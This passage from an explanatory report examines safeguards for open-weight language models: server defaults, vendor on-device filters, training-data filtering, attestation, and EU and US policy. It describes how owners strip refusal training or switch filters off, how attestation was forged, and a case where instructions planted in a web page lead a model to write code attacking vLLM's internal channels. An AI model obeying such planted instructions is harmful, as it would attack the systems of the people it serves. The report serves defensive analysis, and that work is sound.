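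On a narrow reading, the policy covers most of these flaws, because the core library and the server are both on the list. But the project's advice on secure use includes not running the server on an untrusted network. If operators are responsible for every attack from such a network, the policy would cover almost no server flaws exploited by outsiders.

Tokarev and Itach base their case on how people use llama.cpp. Companies run its server as a replacement for OpenAI's API, and GPU owners use it to serve several people from one model. Tokarev and Itach describe the server as typically open to every network interface, although by default it accepts connections only from its own machine. That default partly supports the maintainers, since an operator has to change it to expose the server. But people who use llama.cpp through Ollama or LM Studio may never have heard of its security policy, and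 the project now promotes the software for enterprise servers.

The same dispute arises wherever one project builds on another. PyTorch's developers treat unprotected internal channels as intentional, vLLM's developers pass on the warning about them, and operators have to set up a firewall themselves. That can work for a company with a security team, but a researcher who starts vLLM on a rented machine may not know the channels exist.

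Developers can take on some of this work without slowing the model down, as in LMCache's fix, which restricts the examples to the local machine and runs the containers without root access. Operators who need a more open setup can still choose one deliberately. Changing such defaults probably protects more people than adding another warning to the documentation, because it also helps operators who never read the warnings.

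### What both sides recommend

The two sides agree much more about protection than about responsibility. Tokarev and Itach advise operators not to open llama.cpp's server to the network without a gateway that checks who is calling. Both they and Red Hat recommend leaving off the option that unloads idle models until the operator has confirmed that their build contains the fix. Leaving it off gives up some memory savings but keeps the server working.

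JFrog recommends making LMCache's port reachable only from the local machine or a trusted network. A firewall reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, because any machine that can still connect could attack a vulnerable version. If a university puts all its research servers on one network, for example, a compromised laptop on that network could reach the cache server.

vLLM also limits how much memory a request can claim. By default it rejects media downloads larger than 256 MB and audio longer than ten minutes, and it checks the size of compressed data before expanding it. Operators can restrict which websites the server fetches images from, so that a user can't make it request pages from the university's internal network.

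llama.cpp's maintainers recommend comparing a downloaded model file's hash with a known good value. A match shows that the file is the one its publisher released, but a dishonest publisher can supply a correct hash for a malicious file. The maintainers say there is no reliable way to detect malicious models, so they also recommend running untrusted ones in a sandbox, such as a container or virtual machine.

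A sandbox can keep an intruder who takes over the runtime away from the rest of the computer, but the intruder can still see every prompt and answer the runtime handles. The sandbox also needs network restrictions. vLLM's optional demonstration tool for running model-written code uses a container, but by default that container may be able to reach the local network. If instructions planted in a web page led the model to write malicious code, that code could use the container's network access to attack vLLM's unprotected internal channels.

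## Safeguards when the model runs on the user's hardware

Gateways, guard models and probes all depend on an operator who wants them to work. When Ben runs an open-weight model on his own laptop, he is the operator, and he may not want them. A common argument holds that nothing can then restrain him:

1. Whoever controls a machine can replace the runtime on it.
2. A safeguard in the runtime disappears when someone replaces the runtime.
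3. That leaves only the safeguards in the weights, and whoever has the weights can alter them too.

A determined owner with enough skill and money can probably remove any safeguard from a model running on their own hardware. Safeguards on local models can still be useful, because many owners aren't determined to remove them and some don't fully control their machines.

### Runtimes that the vendor controls

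Apple, Google and Microsoft now supply their operating systems with small language models and the software that runs them. An app sends its prompt to the vendor's runtime, which applies the vendor's filters and returns the answer.

On Android, a system service called AICore runs Google's Gemini Nano model. The architecture described in Google's *Gemini Nano* checks both the prompt and the answer for safety. AICore is isolated from most other software on the phone, and Google says the list of exceptions can change only with a full system update. The Android Developers Blog (2024) adds that AICore handles each request separately and keeps no record of prompts or answers. This protects privacy but rules out any later review for abuse.

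Apple's *Foundation Models* describes a framework that gives apps access to a model on the device and to larger ones on Apple's servers. The on-device model has built-in guardrails, and app developers can add their own instructions and limits on what users may enter. According to a reply in *Model Guardrails Too Restrictive?*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, developers may turn the guardrails off in some cases, though the model may still refuse.

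Windows has a model called Phi Silica. According to Microsoft's *Content moderation*, Windows filters both prompts and answers by default and lets app developers adjust the sensitivity. The default setting allows content with a severity rating of 0 to 3, and a stricter setting allows only 0 and 1. No setting allows high-risk content. Developers also need an unlock token from Microsoft to use the model (Microsoft's *Phi Silica tutorial* links to the request form), so Microsoft can reject an app before it has any users.

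On these devices, the vendor controls the runtime even though someone else owns the hardware, but it protects only its own runtime and model. A user can install llama.cpp on the same Windows laptop and run a different model with no filter. Phone apps can also include llama.cpp, though a phone maker could ban them from its store. To do the same on a laptop, a vendor would have to stop owners from running programs of their choice, which seems far too severe a restriction for the sake of a content filter.

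The vendors' models are also among the least useful for serious misuse. WWDC Notes' *Explore prompt design & safety for on-device foundation models*, a summary of a 2025 Apple session, recommends the on-device model for simple tasks and advises against using it for facts, mathematics or code.

### What defaults do for people who change nothing

A safeguard in the runtime stays in place unless someone removes it, and most people keep their software's default settings. Suppose a million people use a local chat program with a guard model that is on by default, and 2 per cent switch it off. The guard model still covers 980,000 people, but how much harm it prevents depends on what the other 20,000 want to do with the program.

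A filter that is on by default is a reasonable defence against accidents and impulses but a poor one against planned misuse. Someone in distress who asks how many tablets would be fatal probably hasn't changed the settings beforehand, so the filter has a good chance of showing them a helpline instead of a lethal dose. Someone who wants a recipe for sarin will spend five minutes looking for the setting that turns the filter off.

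The hardware's owner isn't always the user. On a family computer or in a university lab, the user may not have permission to change the software. A parent who sets up a filter for a twelve-year-old is in much the same position as an organisation's administrator.

The LiteLLM gateways that still accepted the example administrator key show that people keep even dangerous defaults. But they are weak evidence about whether people would keep a default content filter, because an owner who may never notice an unsafe key will certainly notice when a filter blocks a harmless request.

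False alarms matter more on a laptop than on a commercial service, because an annoyed user can switch the filter off. If a user makes 40 requests a day and the filter wrongly blocks 0.5 per cent of them, it interrupts them about once every five days. At 0.05 per cent, it interrupts them about once every 50 days. False alarms also affect app developers. In *False-positive guardrail blocks guided generation for sports data*, a developer complains that Apple's guardrails blocked a harmless sporting name, and asks whether the more permissive setting for plain text can also apply to structured output.

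llama.cpp and Ollama leave content filtering to the user, so for many local models the default is no filter. Speed is no longer a good reason for this, since ToRA can check answers on a personal device with little delay. A better reason is that somebody would have to decide what counts as harmful, and many people would resent a program on their own computer that refuses to obey them. A visible off switch answers most of that objection. A filter that starts switched on seems worthwhile in chat programs for the general public, but less so in llama.cpp itself, which is mainly a component for developers.

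### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the weights

Refusal training is built into the downloaded model, but it is easy to undo. In a joint report with another committee, the US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) estimated that stripping the safeguards from the latest open-weight model of Zhipu, a Chinese developer, would cost a few thousand dollars in computing time. This is probably because refusal training mostly teaches a model not to use knowledge it still has, so a little further training can lead it to use that knowledge again.

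Another approach is to keep the model from ever learning dangerous information. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents about biology that could help someone make a weapon, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens.

The filter worked in two stages. A simple program first flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list of suspicious words. More than 90 per cent of documents passed this check. A small classifier then selected which of the flagged documents to remove, using only 0.83 per cent as much computation as training the model. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, about 8 per cent of the main training data.

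O'Brien and colleagues tested what the models had learned with questions about related but harmless biology. Always picking the longest answer scored 46 per cent on the original multiple-choice test, against 25 per cent for random guessing, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. They also ran a version that scored each possible answer separately, without showing the model the alternatives. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, but their general knowledge was as good as that of a model trained on the unfiltered data.

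The filtered models also resisted relearning the material. When O'Brien and colleagues trained them further on 300 million tokens of the missing biology, the models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best safeguards added after training. Harmless further training on Wikipedia articles quickly undid those added safeguards but had no effect on the filtered models. Someone who adapts a filtered model to their company's documents therefore won't accidentally restore the dangerous knowledge.

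Three hundred million tokens is still not much. The further training took about 17 hours on two GPUs, and anyone who could do that could probably train for longer. O'Brien and colleagues expect good training material to be harder to obtain than computing time, since the test questions and documents they used had cost other researchers more than $200,000 to prepare.

Filtering fails when the user supplies the missing information, because the filtered models made good use of prompt passages that contained the answer. A local agent with web search could retrieve such passages too, though the user could have found the same information himself. A training method that scrambles a model's activations on dangerous subjects helped against supplied passages, but no combination of defences withstood supplied passages and further training together.

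Filtering also doesn't seem to work for general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with crime. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a developer can filter out precise facts because they come from a few documents, but that a model doesn't need precise knowledge to be rude.

Later research partly supports these results. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) found that filtering had more effect on larger models, which is encouraging because the most dangerous models are large. But their largest model had 1.8 billion parameters, and Kimi K3 has about 1,500 times as many. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) went beyond filtering and trained models against the unwanted knowledge while they learned everything else. With medical knowledge as a stand-in, a billion-parameter model trained this way needed more than 20 times as much further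 training to catch up with an unfiltered model as one trained with filtering alone.

*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) challenges the way these studies measure resistance. A network's weights can be rewritten without changing its output. When the researchers did this to an unfiltered Deep Ignorance model, it gave the same answers but learned the material that filtering removes more slowly than a filtered model did. So relearning time depends partly on how the weights are arranged, and slow relearning doesn't prove that filtering removed the knowledge. Harmless documents may also contain much of what a model needs to learn that material. Filtering may still be useful, but a developer shouldn't treat a good result against one kind of further training as a guarantee.

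### Moonshot's cut to Kimi's hacking skills

Moonshot tried to make Kimi K3.1 Pro, a near-frontier model, less capable of hacking. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data before releasing the weights. The table shows models' results on Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws.

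| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (predecessor) | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 per cent. But they removed only about a sixth of its improvement over K3 (9.5 of 57.2 points), so the released model is still far better at hacking than the one it replaced.

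One reason may be that Moonshot started late. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes the model as K3 with much more training on top. If so, the model had already learned from K3's original data, and Deep Ignorance's results for models filtered from the start don't show how durable the cuts are. Hacking is also harder to isolate than facts about viruses, because a model that can find and repair a bug in a large program has most of the skills it needs to exploit one, and Moonshot wanted a strong coding model.

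Someone who finds K3.1 Pro too limited can also download DeepSeek's model, which did better on the same test. A developer's restraint helps only until a rival releases an equally capable model without similar restraint. Refusals would not have compensated for this in K3's case, because the model helped with hacking without objection when the British and American AI safety institutes tested it, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

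Few people could run either Kimi model at home. At 4.5 bits per weight, K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up about 1.6 TB, roughly 50 times the memory of a 32 GB laptop. Ben would have to rent a server, which would leave a record of who paid, but he would still choose the runtime.

Data filtering therefore weakens the claim that no safeguard in the weights can last, but does not refute it. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) counts filtering among the most durable defences for open-weight models but advises developers not to rely on it alone. Filtering makes a dangerous ability harder and more expensive to obtain, which may be enough to stop someone with little money or expertise.

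### Proving which software a machine runs

Remote attestation lets a processor prove to someone elsewhere which software it has loaded. It usually comes with confidential computing, in which the processor encrypts a program's memory so that even the machine's administrator can't read it.

Suppose the university's counselling service wants to send notes to a hosting company, but only if the company's server runs an agreed version of vLLM, with the agreed guard model and no log of prompts. The check has six steps:

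1. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each processor and issues a certificate for the matching public key.
2. When the server starts, the processor calculates a hash of each piece of software before running it, and combines the hashes into a single measurement.
3. The university's computer sends the server a new random number.
4. The processor signs the random number, the measurement and a public encryption key. The private half of that encryption key never leaves the protected memory.
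5. The university's computer checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate, confirms that the random number is the one it sent, and compares the measurement with the expected value.
6. If everything matches, it encrypts the notes with the public encryption key, so only the software it has just checked can read them.

In the second step, the processor updates the measurement m with each new component,

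m_new = H(m_old, H(component)),

where H is a cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256. Software that starts later can add to the measurement but can't undo what is already in it. If the company removed the guard model from the startup sequence, m would come out differently and the university's computer would refuse to send the notes. The random number prevents the company from replaying an answer that it recorded before making the change.

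Attestation can therefore confirm that a filter is in place, which can't be done by comparing text or activations with a trusted copy. If the measurement includes the weights, it can also confirm that the company serves the advertised model. But attestation only identifies the software, so if that version of vLLM has a memory flaw, an attacker can exploit it without changing the measurement. A matching hash also gives little assurance unless somebody trustworthy has examined the software.

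Apple's Private Cloud Compute service, announced in 2024, handles requests that are too demanding for the model on an iPhone. The phone encrypts each request for particular Apple servers, which must first prove that they run software listed in a public log. Apple publishes that software so that outside researchers can inspect it. The servers delete each request after answering it, and Apple's engineers cannot log in to look at it. As a result, Apple cannot do the kind of abuse review that Anthropic used to find thousands of coordinated accounts.

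NVIDIA has offered a confidential mode on its data-centre GPUs since the H100. In this mode, the GPU proves the state of its software and encrypts the data it exchanges with the CPU. In a 2024 benchmark, engineers at Phala Network, a confidential-computing company, measured a slowdown of less than about 7 per cent for typical requests to language models, and almost none for the largest models. The calculation inside the GPU runs at full speed, so most of the delay comes from encrypting data on its way in and out. A slowdown of 7 per cent would reduce the OPT-13B server's 1,900 tokens a second to about 1,770, which most operators could accept.

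Physical access is a more serious problem. In autumn 2025, separate research teams published three attacks, Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, on the protected memory of Intel and AMD processors. The attacks required physical access to the machine and equipment costing about $50 to $1,000. TEE.fail recovered keys that processors use to sign attestations, which let the researchers forge attestations, including for a server with NVIDIA's confidential GPUs. Intel and AMD replied that their designs were never meant to withstand physical attacks. The university can still get some protection if the hosting company keeps its servers in a guarded building, but it then has to trust the guards as well as the processors.

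### Could attestation bind an unwilling owner?

The check on the hosting company works because the university can refuse to send its notes. Once Ben has an open-weight model on his disk, he needs nothing more from anyone. A developer could request proof of which runtime his laptop is using, but he could ignore the request and the model would still run.

A developer could keep some control by distributing encrypted weights and releasing the key only to machines verified to be running an approved runtime. Film studios protect streamed films in a similar way. The model would no longer be open-weight in the usual sense, since users couldn't inspect it or run it as they liked.

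Such a scheme would also have to withstand the attacks of 2025 in a harder setting than a data centre. A data-centre operator normally has a reputation to lose and keeps strangers away from the hardware, whereas a home user who attacks the scheme owns the machine and can work on it for months. After a single successful extraction, the weights can circulate without any protection. If 10,000 people had the encrypted model and each had an independent one in 1,000 chance of extracting it, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.999^10,000, or more than 99.99 per cent.

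Other services could give owners a reason to cooperate. A bank might let an AI agent make payments only if the agent's machine proves, through attestation, that it runs an approved runtime with a working filter. Ben might accept that on one machine for the convenience, but he could still write malware with a different runtime on another. Attestation can restrict access to a service the owner wants, but it can't control what the owner does without that service. Requiring it would also shut out honest people who use modified software, so it seems justified for payments but not for reading a newspaper.

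### What users gain from running a model themselves

Control over the hardware lets Ben remove a filter, but it also protects Ana's privacy. If the counselling service ran its model on a computer in its own office, no other customer could learn about her from response times, and an eavesdropper on the internet would have no packets to measure. A provider also could not secretly pass her notes to another company, as Anthropic accuses Moonshot of doing with its customers' requests. The service would still have to protect the computer from thieves and malware.

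Local models also keep working when a provider's service is unavailable. Google's *About Android AICore* lists use without an internet connection among the benefits of its service. Someone who has downloaded open weights has a stronger guarantee, because the developer can't withdraw the model, raise its price or replace it with a version that behaves differently. A clinic that has spent months testing a model may value that more than the newest features.

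Finally, outsiders can inspect a model whose weights they hold, which is why most of the published research on quantization, probes and altered safety training used open-weight models. For example, O'Brien and colleagues published their models from Deep Ignorance, and a year later other researchers used them to challenge the study's main conclusion.

These benefits don't depend on a model being able to design a weapon or break into a bank, so a developer can filter dangerous material out of the training data and still keep nearly all the benefits. The trade-off is harder for skills like hacking, which defenders need as much as attackers do.

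### European rules for downloadable models

The EU's AI Act puts most of its duties for general-purpose models on the provider, usually the company that develops the model and offers it in Europe. Providers normally have to write technical documentation for the authorities and for companies that build on the model. The Commission's guidelines, in a copy published by PPC Land (2025), exempt downloadable models under a free and open-source licence from these transparency duties, unless the model poses "systemic risk". The provider of an exempt model still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of its training data.

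The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A common estimate of training compute is

operations = 6 × parameters × training tokens.

For a Deep Ignorance model, that gives 6 × 6.9 billion × 550 billion, or about 2.3 × 10^22, which is less than 1/400 of the threshold. An open licence reduces a provider's obligations only below the threshold. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers of models above it, including open-source ones, must notify the Commission and take steps to make the model safe and secure.

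Not every downloadable model counts as open source. Slaughter and May's *What do the open source exemptions for GPAI models mean for you* explains that a licence does not qualify if it allows only research or non-commercial use, or if it requires a separate licence above a certain number of users. The House Homeland Security Committee found that some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, so the open source exemption may not cover models released under them.

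The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate a model, restrict access to it in the EU and fine the provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It cannot use these powers to delete copies that people have already downloaded. The rules can do the most good before release, when a provider can still filter the training data or withhold the weights.

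### The US House committees' report

In the United States, the debate is more about where a model comes from. On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. They examined Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. The chairs compared the models to Huawei's network equipment, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked well. Congress later had to set up a $5 billion programme to replace that equipment.

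They consider models harder to remove than equipment, because a company can download a model once, adapt and rename it, and build it into a product without disclosing its origin. An inspector who can find a radio on a mast may not recognise a fine-tuned model inside a customer-service program.

*US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists several of the report's 12 recommendations, including a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and in sensitive functions of critical infrastructure. The chairs also want a standard for where models come from, systematic tests of Chinese models, and an "AI bill of materials" that lists the models inside a product. They also call for an American open-weight initiative, so they don't object to open weights as such.

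The measures that Smalley lists would affect companies and public bodies, but none would stop a private person from running a Chinese model on a laptop. The ban could work for federal contractors because they could lose their contracts. The bill of materials, however, depends on honest records. A contractor could use attestation to prove the hash of the weights it runs, but fine-tuning changes the hash. The proof therefore wouldn't reveal that a renamed model was originally Chinese unless someone had recorded its origin.
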